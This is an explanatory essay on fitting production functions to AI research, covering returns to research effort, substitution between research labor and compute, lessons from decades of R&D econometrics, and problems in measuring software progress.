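# What the Record of R&amp;D Econometrics Implies for Fitted Models of AI Research

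## AI research production functions and the quantities they estimate

A production function is an equation for the amount of an output, such as bread, given the amounts of its inputs, such as bakers and ovens. In an AI research production function, the output is software progress, meaning improvement in the algorithms, data and training methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. The inputs are research labor and research compute, the computing power that a laboratory uses for experiments rather than for training or serving the models it releases. Economists have fitted equations of this kind to the R&D of companies and countries since the 1970s. The AI versions mostly date from the 2020s, and several forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself depend on them.

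Analysts fit an equation mainly because nobody has yet observed AI research running without people. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI's contribution to research labor as zero before 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite company figures showing that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But most of the usable record still comes from years when people did the research, so an analyst estimates how progress responded to human labor, then substitutes AI labor in the equation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the assumption this requires, which is that human researchers, AI researchers and experiments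 combine into one quantity of research effort, and that this effort acts on existing algorithms in the same way regardless of its source.

At stake is whether automated research would speed up and go on speeding up, or give a single boost and then fade. Chan and colleagues argue that in the accelerating case years of advances could fit into months, which would leave governments less time to respond to new dangers and raise the risk that people lose control of the systems. Much of their case on diminishing returns comes down to one number, r, the returns to research effort, and r is a ratio of two exponents. So a good deal of policy urgency hangs on whether a fitted fraction comes out a bit above 1 or a bit below it. (They also list tasks that resist automation and the months that training runs take, neither of which appears in the basic equation.)

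### The equation, exponent by exponent

The economist Charles Jones proposed the ancestor of the AI equation in 1995 as an account of productivity growth across a whole economy. Later authors applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set it out with a single research input. The version for AI splits that input in two:

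g_S = θ · L^a · C^c · S^(−β)

Here g_S is the growth rate of software, S is its current level, L is research labor and C is research compute. The value of the constant θ depends on the units chosen. Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed.

The exponent a describes how the pace of progress responds to labor. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, calculate it by multiplying two numbers. The first is a penalty for working in parallel, because researchers duplicate each other's efforts and some steps have to wait for others. They set this at 0.6 in their central case. The second is the weight of labor relative to compute in research, which they put at 0.5. This gives an a of 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers would make software improve only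 23% faster. They concede that they know of no good evidence for the 0.6.

The corresponding exponent for compute, c, is also 0.3 in their central case. Doubling both staff and compute would therefore raise the pace by 52%.

The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as it accumulates. If β is 0.25, the same people on the same machines would improve software 16% more slowly after each doubling of its level. The usual explanation is that researchers can find each idea only once and tend to find the easy ones early. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

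L is the weakest part of the equation because it is a single quantity, which means that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that on this logic some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Davidson and Houlden account for quality by counting software as doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many parallel copies would. This keeps the algebra simple but makes measurement difficult, because someone has to decide how many copies of an older model a smarter one is worth.

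### Returns to research effort

The returns to software R&D, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. With compute fixed, r equals a/β. If research labor grows at a steady rate g_L, that growth raises software's growth rate, g_S, in proportion to a·g_L, while increasing difficulty lowers it in proportion to β·g_S. The two effects cancel when g_S = (a/β)·g_L. If a/β is 2, software doubles twice for every doubling of labor. Erdil and colleagues describe the ratio g_S/g_L as the rough and ready way to estimate returns. Published values fall on both sides of 1.

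As long as people do the research, software settles into steady growth whatever the value of r. Things change once AI supplies the labor, because better software then means more researchers on the same machines. L rises in proportion to S, and with compute fixed the equation shrinks to

g_S = constant · S^(a−β)

Each doubling of software now multiplies the pace by 2^a, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because the problems are harder. Suppose a is 0.6 and the last doubling took six months.

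With β at 0.4, r is 1.5. The larger workforce multiplies the pace by 1.52 and the added difficulty divides it by 1.32, so research runs 1.15 times as fast as before. The next doubling takes 5.2 months and the one after that about 4.5.

With β at 0.8, r is 0.75. The workforce effect is still 1.52, but the difficulty effect is now 1.74, so research runs at 0.87 of its former pace. The next doubling takes 6.9 months, and the one after that about 7.9. If r were exactly 1, every doubling would take six months.

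Whether progress speeds up depends only on r, but how sharply it does also depends on a, which illustrations of r often leave out. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) start from a doubling time of one month and find that the next doubling takes 19 days if r is 3 and 41 days if r is 0.7. They note that their calculation ignores duplication among parallel researchers. This is equivalent to setting a to 1. With a at 0.3, the same values of r give about 26 and 33 days. Two analysts who agree on r could therefore still expect very different amounts of progress over a year.

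Software can still improve quickly when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson call this case a "fizzle", but in their example with r at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If r stayed above 1 forever, software would in theory become infinitely good in finite time, which is impossible. Davidson and Houlden therefore lower r by a fixed amount at each doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling. In their model, a value of r describes only one moment, and progress accelerates only while r is above 1.

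### What unlimited data could still leave open

Economists call a parameter identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine a single value for it. The exponents in the AI equation fail this test rather easily.

If laboratories always expand staff and compute in the same proportion, L and C rise together, and historical data can identify only the sum a + c. If that sum is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the record would be the same whether a is 0.5 and c is 0.1 or a is 0.1 and c is 0.5. But the two cases would lead to different outcomes if AI took over the research while compute stayed fixed. With a at 0.5, r is 1.25 and progress accelerates, while with a at 0.1, r is 0.25 and progress fades quickly. Only episodes in which labor and compute moved separately could distinguish the two cases, even with another century of data.

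The example is uncomfortably close to the real case. For their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues use the same growth rate, a tripling each year, for human researchers and for experimental compute. Dividing software growth by labor growth in such a period gives (a + c)/β, which is 1.5 in both imaginary worlds and too high in both as a guide to what happens with compute fixed. (Their own "return to research" is a return to all inputs together, and they bring in the contribution of AI capabilities through separate terms.)

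A milder version of the problem concerns units. Software has no natural scale, and squaring the index of its level halves β. Tadepalli gives the link between the technology index and the supply of AI labor its own exponent. Squaring the index halves that exponent too, so the ratio that serves as r does not change. This is a good reason to report r rather than β, but it helps only with the choice of scale. Compute that grew in step with labor is still a problem for the ratio.

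### How easily labor replaces compute

The equation multiplies a power of L by a power of C, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form. This form is a common default in this literature. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses it for new knowledge, with researchers and computing resources as inputs, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) adopts it before considering a more general form. Cobb-Douglas implies that even with compute fixed, enough extra labor can raise the pace of research without limit. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks machine learning advances by running experiments, which require compute.

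The more general version is the constant-elasticity form. Whitfill and Wu write research effort F as

F = [γ · C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. As σ approaches 1 the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, labor stands in for compute readily. Below 1, the scarce input becomes a bottleneck. The table gives research effort when the two inputs have equal weight, compute stays at 1 and labor grows from 1.

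| Research labor | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Effort, σ = 1 | Effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 31.6 | 266 |

With σ at 0.5, effort cannot exceed 2, however much labor is added. But the three columns are hard to tell apart when labor only doubles, which is about the range that ordinary data cover. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) criticizes economists' estimates of σ because they often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while full automation would raise research labor by several orders of magnitude.

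The ceiling is also extremely sensitive to σ when σ is just below 1. With equal weights it equals 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 16 when σ is 0.8 and 512 when σ is 0.9. An estimate with a statistical error of 0.1, which would be very precise for this kind of work, therefore couldn't distinguish a bottleneck that binds almost at once from one that hardly matters for years. Existing estimates are much less precise than that. Whitfill and Wu get values on opposite sides of 1 from two versions of the same model.

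The value of σ also affects r. In the column where σ is 0.5, the elasticity of effort to labor is 1/(L + 1). It starts at one half, falls to a quarter when labor has tripled, and is one eleventh at ten times the labor. Ignoring duplication, and with β at 0.25, r starts at 2 and falls to 1 once labor has tripled. A correct estimate of r from today's mix of people and machines could therefore still be a poor guide to what happens after automation. Whitfill and Wu derive the long-run conditions for explosive growth. If σ equals 1, a must exceed β, as above. If σ is above 1, the condition is easier to meet because it no longer depends on the weight on compute. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. They find this fairly implausible, since a constant staff of human researchers could then have caused explosive growth on its own.

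### Why the older R&D numbers do not transfer directly

Most of the econometric record on R&D concerns the elasticity of a firm's output with respect to its R&D capital, rather than r or σ. R&D capital is the firm's accumulated research spending, less a portion written off each year as old knowledge loses its value. Economists relate the firm's sales or value added to this stock, alongside its workers and plant. An elasticity of 0.1 would mean that a firm with 10% more R&D capital produces about 1% more.

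The gap between that 0.1 and an r of 1.2 doesn't show that AI forecasters are too optimistic, because the firm's elasticity also includes the effect of technology on output. If a doubling of cumulative research doubles the firm's technology r times, and technology 1% better raises its output by m percent, then the elasticity of output to R&D capital is roughly r times m. A value of 0.1 is consistent with an r of 2 and an m of 0.05, or with an r of 0.2 and an m of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues use separate production functions for algorithmic efficiency, AI capabilities and economic output. A regression on firms' sales relates R&D to sales without measuring the technology in between, and sales also depend on prices, on rivals and on research that other firms paid for.

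The elasticity to R&D capital can't be used to infer σ either, because it measures the response at one mix of inputs, and σ describes how that response changes as the mix shifts. In the first row of the table, the elasticity of effort to labor is one half in all three columns, so even a perfect estimate of it there would not narrow down σ. Economists have estimated σ directly, but the estimates used in this debate come mainly from workers and machinery. Forethought discusses an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and objects that a washing-machine factory has no equivalent to running smaller experiments.

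Some of the older work does estimate the production of ideas itself. Erdil and colleagues point to studies that take patents or economy-wide productivity as the output, and research spending or numbers of researchers as the input. These studies are the closest to the AI equation, though their estimates need conversion too. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from an exponent of about 0.4 for human labor on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Because its own input is money rather than labor, it multiplies that exponent by 0.35 to account for how much research labor responds to spending, which gives 0.14.

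## What R&D regressions have found since the 1970s

Most studies of what firms gain from R&D fit some version of a regression that the economist Zvi Griliches set out in 1979. In logarithms it is a sum:

log Y = f + t + u·log N + v·log P + e·log K + error

Here Y is output, N is the number of workers, P is plant and equipment, and K is R&D capital. The term f varies by firm and captures whatever makes one firm permanently more productive than another, while t varies by year and captures booms and recessions. The coefficient e is the elasticity of output with respect to R&D capital.

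Nobody can observe K, so economists build it from spending records. They usually write off 15% of last year's stock and add this year's spending. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, a survey of about fifty years of this work, trace the 15% rate to a value that Griliches settled on early. Direct estimates of the true rate run from about 10% to 36%, but the choice barely affects e. If a firm's spending grows steadily, a different rate multiplies its stock by a constant, and in logarithms that constant becomes part of f.

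A typical dataset covers a few hundred manufacturers over about a decade. The studies that Hall and colleagues tabulate include samples of 133 American firms from 1966 to 1977, 197 French firms from 1980 to 1987 and 443 German firms from 1979 to 1989. Even the smaller samples can hold more than a thousand yearly observations. Few datasets record the prices each firm charged, so economists usually adjust sales for inflation with an industry-wide price index.

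Some studies instead estimate a rate of return, the extra output per year from one more dollar of R&D capital. It equals the elasticity e divided by the ratio of R&D capital to annual output. With e at 0.07, a firm whose R&D capital is worth half a year's output earns 14%, and one whose R&D capital is worth a tenth of a year's output earns 70%. Firms with different ratios can't have both the same elasticity and the same return, so the analyst has to choose which to treat as constant across firms.

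### The average elasticity and the spread around it

The most thorough review is a meta-analysis, *R&D and productivity in OECD firms and industries* (2016), in which Ugur, Trushin and colleagues statistically pooled 1,253 estimates from 65 studies published between 1980 and 2013. They included every estimate the studies reported, because earlier reviewers had relied on preferred or representative estimates, which tend to be high. They also tested for publication bias by checking whether less precise estimates were systematically larger, and accounted for the similarity between estimates from the same study.

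Ugur and colleagues find a mean elasticity of 0.077 for firms and 0.074 for industries. For anyone hoping to use these means elsewhere, the spread of the estimates matters more. Sampling error cannot account for 98% of the variation among the firm-level elasticities, and the figure is still 97% after controlling for features of the studies such as the country, the statistical method and the measure of output.

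The 98% is a share, and it can be high either because the estimates lie far apart or because each one is precise. The spread itself is more informative. In their fitted model, the underlying elasticity varies from study to study with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which falls to about 0.05 after controlling for study features. If the elasticities follow a bell curve, the one behind a new study would probably lie between −0.04 and 0.20. The 95% interval for the mean is much narrower, at 0.05 to 0.10, but the wider range applies when the average is used in a new setting, such as an AI laboratory.

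Estimates also scatter inside single studies. Ugur, Trushin and colleagues (2015), in an earlier draft under the same title, list 75 elasticities from one study of American firms that run from −0.26 to 0.65. The draft and the later version also disagree about publication bias, though they use almost the same estimates. The draft sorts elasticities by whether they come from comparing firms or from following firms over time, and finds substantial bias in both groups. The later version sorts them by firm and industry, and finds no significant bias in either. (The test often misses bias that is there, so the second result is weak reassurance.)

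### A return lower than depreciation

Ugur and colleagues put the average gross return to R&D at about 14%, before subtracting the value that old knowledge loses each year. Most of the underlying studies put that loss at 15%. The average firm would then lose about 1% a year on its R&D capital, which would make decades of corporate investment hard to explain. Ugur and colleagues conclude that the estimates are too low.

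To estimate the return to R&D directly, economists regress output growth on R&D spending as a share of output. Part of the problem with these regressions is timing, since they compare growth with R&D spending in the same year. They also treat every dollar spent as an addition to the stock of knowledge, although much of the spending only replaces knowledge that has gone out of date.

Hall and colleagues calculate that the regression estimate equals the true gross return multiplied by g/(g + d), where g is the growth rate of R&D spending and d is the depreciation rate of knowledge. If spending grows by 10% a year and knowledge depreciates by 15%, the estimate is two fifths of the true gross return. A measured return of 14% would then mean a true gross return of 35% and a net return of 20% after subtracting depreciation.

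The correction may be smaller in practice. When Hall and Mairesse used net instead of gross R&D spending in their study of French firms, the return rose by only 5 to 7 percentage points. Applying that change to the 14% would leave a net return of about 5%. The same regressions are therefore compatible with a slight loss, a modest profit or a very good one. The write-off rate had little effect on the elasticity, but it helps determine whether the net return is positive or negative.

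The basic AI equation has no depreciation term, so this problem does not arise there. But the 14% coefficient fails a simple check on whether it measures what its name suggests, although it is highly significant and comes from 192 firm-level estimates. An estimate of r from a handful of data points deserves at least the same check.

### How method moves the answer

The most important choice is between levels and changes. A regression in levels compares firms with each other. Well-managed companies may both do more R&D and produce more per worker for unrelated reasons, so e would include some of the difference in management. A first-differenced regression relates each firm's growth in output to the growth in its own R&D capital. This removes anything permanent about the firm, but also most of the variation in R&D. Measurement errors make up more of what remains, and they push the estimate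 toward zero.

The elasticity can be much larger when economists compare firms than when they follow each firm over time. Hall and colleagues list a study of 390 French firms in which the elasticity is 0.18 in levels and 0.02 in growth rates, which correspond to rates of return of about 128% and zero. But in the sample of 133 American firms, the elasticity is smaller when economists compare firms (0.05) than when they follow each firm over time (0.09).

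Ugur and colleagues estimate how far each choice shifts a firm-level elasticity, holding the other features of the study constant:

| Feature of the study | Shift in elasticity |
|---|---|
| First differences, compared with pooled levels | −0.053 |
| Differences over several years, compared with pooled levels | −0.021 |
| Deviations from each firm's own average, compared with pooled levels | −0.008 |
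| Value added as output, compared with sales or gross output | +0.048 |
| R&D capital built with the usual write-off recipe | +0.050 |
| Firms that do a lot of R&D | +0.021 |
| Small firms | −0.017 |
| R&D paid for by government | −0.142 |

With a mean of 0.077, first-differencing alone removes about two thirds of the effect. A study that uses value added in levels would on average report an elasticity 0.10 higher than one that uses sales in first differences, and this gap is larger than the mean itself. Neither study would be doing anything unusual. (The figure for government money rests on only a few studies.)

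Hall and colleagues report several estimates of the elasticity for about 200 Dutch manufacturers. With sales as the measure of output, the estimates lie between 0.006 and 0.014. They lie between 0.046 and 0.099 with value added, which is a firm's output minus the materials it buys, and with researchers and laboratory equipment removed from the ordinary counts of workers and plant to avoid counting them twice. Across the whole literature, however, Ugur and colleagues find that correcting for double counting makes no significant difference, so a correction that matters in one dataset may not matter in another.

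The estimates also depend on how the data are cleaned. In one American study that Hall and colleagues cite, discarding influential outliers lowered the estimated return to R&D by 3.8%, while switching to a method that gives extreme observations less weight lowered it by 29.5%. Mergers also distort estimates, because when one company buys another, its R&D and sales jump together, which looks like a large effect of research. Griliches and Mairesse found that excluding merged firms sharply reduced the elasticity estimated from changes within firms, but not the elasticity estimated by comparing firms.

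Workforce quality also affects the estimates. In French manufacturing, the elasticity estimated by comparing firms falls by half when workers with different qualifications are included as separate inputs. Firms that do more R&D also employ more highly qualified people, so a plain headcount leaves part of skill's contribution in e. Using a single L in the AI equation could lead to the same mistake, because laboratories may have hired better researchers as well as more of them.

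The estimated return to R&D can depend heavily on how price indexes treat improvements in quality. Griliches regressed productivity growth on R&D across American industries for 1973 to 1989 and got a return of 35.7%, but only 13.4% without the computer industry. Computers were the only industry whose official price index allowed for improvements in quality, so better products showed up as more output only in that industry. When Griliches made similar allowances for semiconductors and drugs, the estimated return on the same research rose to 34.8%, even with computers left out.

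### Why returns should vary even with perfect data

Hall and colleagues warn that measuring the return to R&D is not a search for a "scientific constant". A firm chooses its research based on what it expects to earn, and competition for investment should pull expected returns toward the cost of capital. But economists measure what the firm actually earned. This depends on what rivals did and on the state of the economy, much of which nobody could have predicted when the research began.

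A firm's knowledge loses commercial value when a rival brings out something better, so the depreciation rate depends on how crowded and fast-moving the industry is. One set of estimates in the survey ranges from 15% for drug companies to 36% for makers of electrical products. Rates of return differ even more across industries. One study of large firms found 25% in chemicals and 160% in transportation equipment.

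Market power adds to the variation. Most studies deflate sales with an industry-wide price index, so a firm that can raise its prices above its competitors' looks more productive. Ugur and colleagues point out that the revenue effect and the true productivity effect are the same only under perfect competition. A new product that lets a company charge more may therefore raise its revenue and measured productivity without being much of a technical advance.

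This applies less to r than to a return measured in revenue, because a laboratory's algorithms don't get worse when a rival finds better ones. But a laboratory's strategy can still affect estimates of r. If a laboratory moved half its staff from speculative work on new architectures to cutting the cost of existing training runs, measured software progress per researcher might well rise for a year or two, even though ideas would be no easier to find. An r fitted to those years would partly reflect the laboratory's priorities.

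### What has held steady

The estimates also largely agree. Only one study in the meta-analysis has a negative median estimate. Hall and colleagues find elasticities between 0.01 and 0.25, centered on about 0.08. Two earlier meta-analyses give averages of 0.118 and, after a correction for publication bias, 0.098. The reviews share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Still, different authors using different rules for choosing estimates arrived at central estimates between 0.077 and 0.118.

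The age of the data seems to matter little. Ugur and colleagues ran 16 further regressions to test whether the age of the sample affected the results, and 14 showed no significant effect. This is somewhat surprising given how much industry changed between the 1960s and the 2000s, and it counts against the view that the elasticity merely reflects when and where it was measured.

Hall and colleagues also conclude that elasticities have proved steadier than rates of return. They consider returns of 20% to 30% most likely but allow for values as high as 75%, and they cite a study of American firms in which small changes to the sample greatly changed the estimated return. In the meta-analysis's fitted model, however, firm-level returns vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points around a mean of 14%, proportionally a much smaller spread than for elasticities. Whether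 elasticities are steadier may therefore depend on which studies one includes.

The averages from the different reviews agree to within a factor of about 1.5. That could be enough for a finance ministry deciding whether to subsidize R&D, but it is of limited use to AI forecasters, who need to know which side of a threshold r falls on. An r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2 also differ by a factor of 1.5, and they imply opposite forecasts.

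### Regressions on the production of ideas

A smaller group of studies comes closer to r by making new knowledge the output. The usual equation is

new knowledge per year = constant · R^λ · A^φ

where R is research effort and A is the existing stock of knowledge. The exponent λ reflects the penalty for parallel work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent φ measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. Dividing both sides by A turns this into the AI equation with a single input. The difficulty exponent β is then 1 − φ, and the returns to research effort are λ/(1 − φ).

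Each exponent has its own meta-analysis. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, find an average φ below 1 but close to it. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, find an average λ of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias.

A forecaster can use these averages to calculate r, but the result depends heavily on the small gap between φ and 1. With λ at 0.2, r is 0.67 if φ is 0.7, exactly 1 if φ is 0.8, 2 if φ is 0.9, and 4 if φ is 0.95. At φ = 1, ideas no longer get harder to find and the ratio has no finite value. *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), a draft of the first meta-analysis, reports a confidence interval for φ whose upper end is above 1. Even a fairly precise estimate of φ can therefore leave r almost unknown.

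A φ close to 1 favors an r above 1, but this is not reliable evidence. The average estimates of φ and λ come from separate meta-analyses, and combining them to get r assumes that they describe the same research. φ also tends to be lower when the knowledge stock is something other than patents, so the estimate of r depends partly on the measure economists choose. Instrumental variables, which use outside sources of variation in the inputs, tend to give a lower φ, which lowers r, but a higher λ, which raises it.

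A λ of 0.2 is a third of the value that Davidson and Houlden assume for the same penalty. If it applied to AI, doubling all research inputs would speed up progress by 15% rather than 52%. A smaller λ does not change r if an analyst takes r from the ratio of past growth rates, because the same history then implies a smaller β. It would still make any acceleration or slowdown after automation gentler.

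In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology, or of an economy, by the effective number of researchers working on it. This avoids estimating the exponents separately. They find that research productivity has fallen sharply in a wide range of industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

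Falling research productivity shows only that β is positive, not that r is below 1. Chip density doubled about every two years, or some 20 times over four decades, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is 4.2 doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives a rough estimate of r, close to 5.

The same arithmetic gives very different answers elsewhere. Average yields of four major crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research effort rose between threefold and more than 25-fold, depending on the crop and on which research one counts, so the ratio is between 0.2 and 0.6. For the American economy as a whole, Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant. If income per person grows by 2% a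 year, it doubles every 35 years, and the ratio is about 0.4.

The pattern can also change over time within a field. For breast cancer and heart disease, the evidence suggests that ideas may have become easier to find at first and harder later. A β fitted to the early years would have had the wrong sign for the later years.

A single way of measuring research productivity gives returns from about 0.2 to about 5, depending on the field. These differences are much larger than the effect of any choice of method in the table above. An AI forecaster who borrows a value first has to decide whether software is most like chips, crops or the whole economy. Chips seem closest, but that is a judgment about technology that none of these regressions can confirm. The figure for chips also includes the contribution of better equipment, so it probably overstates r when compute is held fixed.

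## Measuring software progress, the output of the function

Fitting the AI equation requires a number for S, the level of software. Researchers can count the components on a chip or weigh a harvest, but for most companies economists have only revenue, adjusted by an industry-wide price index. Haltiwanger, an economist who works with firm data, points out that any gap between a firm's own price and the industry's then becomes part of the firm's measured productivity, which R&D is supposed to explain.

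Suppose two companies each make 1,000 lamps a year and sell them for $10. Company A's researchers improve its assembly line, so that the same workers and machines make 1,250 lamps, and A cuts its price to $8 to sell them all. Company B's researchers develop a new design, which B patents. B still makes 1,000 lamps but now charges $12. The average of the two prices is still $10, so the industry price index does not change. Output is estimated by dividing revenue by this average price. A's revenue is still $10,000, which gives 1,000 lamps, so its research seems to have achieved nothing. B's revenue of $12,000 gives 1,200 lamps, 200 more than it made.

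Some of that 20% is real progress if B's customers are paying for a better lamp, but none of it is if they are paying because the patent keeps rivals out. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. They found that producers that make more from the same inputs tend to charge less, while those that look productive when output is measured by revenue tend to charge more.

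Hall and colleagues show how the two effects mix in a regression. Suppose that 1% more R&D capital raises the quantity a firm can make by x percent and the demand for its products by z percent, and that a 1% price rise reduces the number of units it sells by n percent. The elasticity of revenue to R&D capital is then

x · (1 − 1/n) + z/n

If n is 4, an elasticity of 0.075, about the average for firms, could mean that x is 0.1 and z is zero, or that x is zero and z is 0.3. Anyone who wants to know how fast the technology improved needs to separate the two cases, which requires a record of each firm's prices. Hall and colleagues note that the distinction doesn't matter for measuring what the firm earned from its research, since a higher price is a gain to the firm.

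Price indexes also miss improvements in quality. In *Quality Adjustment in Industry Deflators Strengthens Estimated Innovation–Productivity Relationships*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) compare two official American indexes for 1997 to 2023. Computer prices fell by 5.0% a year in the producer index and by 12.9% a year in the consumer index, which adjusts more fully for quality. Over 26 years, prices fall to about a quarter of their starting level at the first rate and to about one thirty-sixth at the second. When Atalay and colleagues used consumer prices to correct each industry's productivity growth, the estimated effect of past R&D and patenting roughly doubled. Much of this comes from the computer and electronics industry, without which the corrected estimates are only about a quarter as large.

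AI software would be even harder. To deflate a laboratory's revenue, an economist would need to know how much better this year's model is than last year's, which is what the economist is trying to measure. AI researchers therefore try to measure the software directly instead of using prices.

### Compute needed to reach a fixed target

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a model needs to reach a given level of capability. That level is often a pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. By their figures, the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

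This measure fixes the test text and the loss a model has to reach on it. It lets the architecture, the training data and the rest of the recipe vary, as it should, because research improves those. But it measures only how well the model predicts that text. It also handles training data badly, because a model whose training data resemble the test text will have a lower loss on it without necessarily being better at anything else.

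Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran into this when they tried to separate the contributions of data and model design. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. Because the datasets differed, they couldn't compare losses, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks and accepted noisier results. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score twelvefold, and better recipes had cut it 3.7-fold. At this scale, a comparison that held the data constant would have missed about two thirds of the progress on a log scale.

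### Benchmark indices and task time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a smaller index of mathematics benchmarks. The probability that a model answers a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, multiplied by how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

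An index of this kind uses a fixed rule to turn scores into ability, so analysts can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. It doesn't hold training compute constant, so a model can score higher because its developer improved the software or bought more chips. It also doesn't hold constant the compute a model uses while answering, or the list of benchmarks, which evaluators extend as models do well on the old ones. The choice of benchmarks may explain why indices disagree. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compares Epoch's ECI with Anthropic's index and guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic work, while Epoch's depends more on hard mathematics.

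The scale is also arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its mathematics index, to match the ECI, but it could as easily have chosen 0 and 1. Percentage growth in the index is therefore meaningless, and an analyst who wants r must first convert points into another unit. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that implies about 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of training compute. On that conversion, 20 points correspond to a 22-fold increase in compute. To isolate the contribution of software, the analyst must then subtract the growth in actual training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of this growth have been uncertain for models since 2024.

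METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by task time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This measure fixes the tasks, the human timings and the success rate, but like the index, it doesn't fix how much compute is used to train the model or to run it on the task. Hours are easier to understand than index points, but a doubled horizon doesn't necessarily mean that software has doubled in the sense the AI equation requires.

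Benchmarks with automatic scoring can also overstate how useful a model's work is. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of the real software projects used in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. Growth rates would not be affected if that share stayed constant, but it could rise over time if developers train their models mainly to pass automatic tests. The benchmark would then overstate the rate of progress.

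### How growing compute can look like better software

If a laboratory stopped doing research and spent all its money on chips, its software would stop improving, so g_S in the AI equation should be zero. Yet its software could still appear to improve every year, depending on which older algorithm the analyst compares it with.

This can happen because some algorithms save more compute at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced after 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured how the loss fell as compute increased. After they subtracted the part of the loss that no model could remove, the rest fell in proportion to compute^(−0.067) for the LSTM and compute^(−0.093) for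 the Transformer. This small difference in exponents implies that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a lenient loss target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one.

Most other innovations brought modest gains. Gundlach and colleagues removed newer components from a small Transformer one at a time, including the optimizer, the normalization method and the way the model encodes word order, and most made a difference of less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate estimates gave a total advantage over the LSTM of 21.7 times, while the measured total was 7.9 times. Even after adding estimates from other studies for data, tokenizers and a design called mixture of experts, they found less than a hundredfold improvement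 for small models.

An influential earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. For comparison, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their own results to 2023 levels of compute and got 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. In logarithms, 88% of this gain comes from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data.

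Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, with compute growing each year as it has in practice. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. If research effort tripled each year, an analyst who used the LSTM as a baseline would get an r of about 0.44 even though, as in the frozen laboratory, nobody discovered anything during the period.

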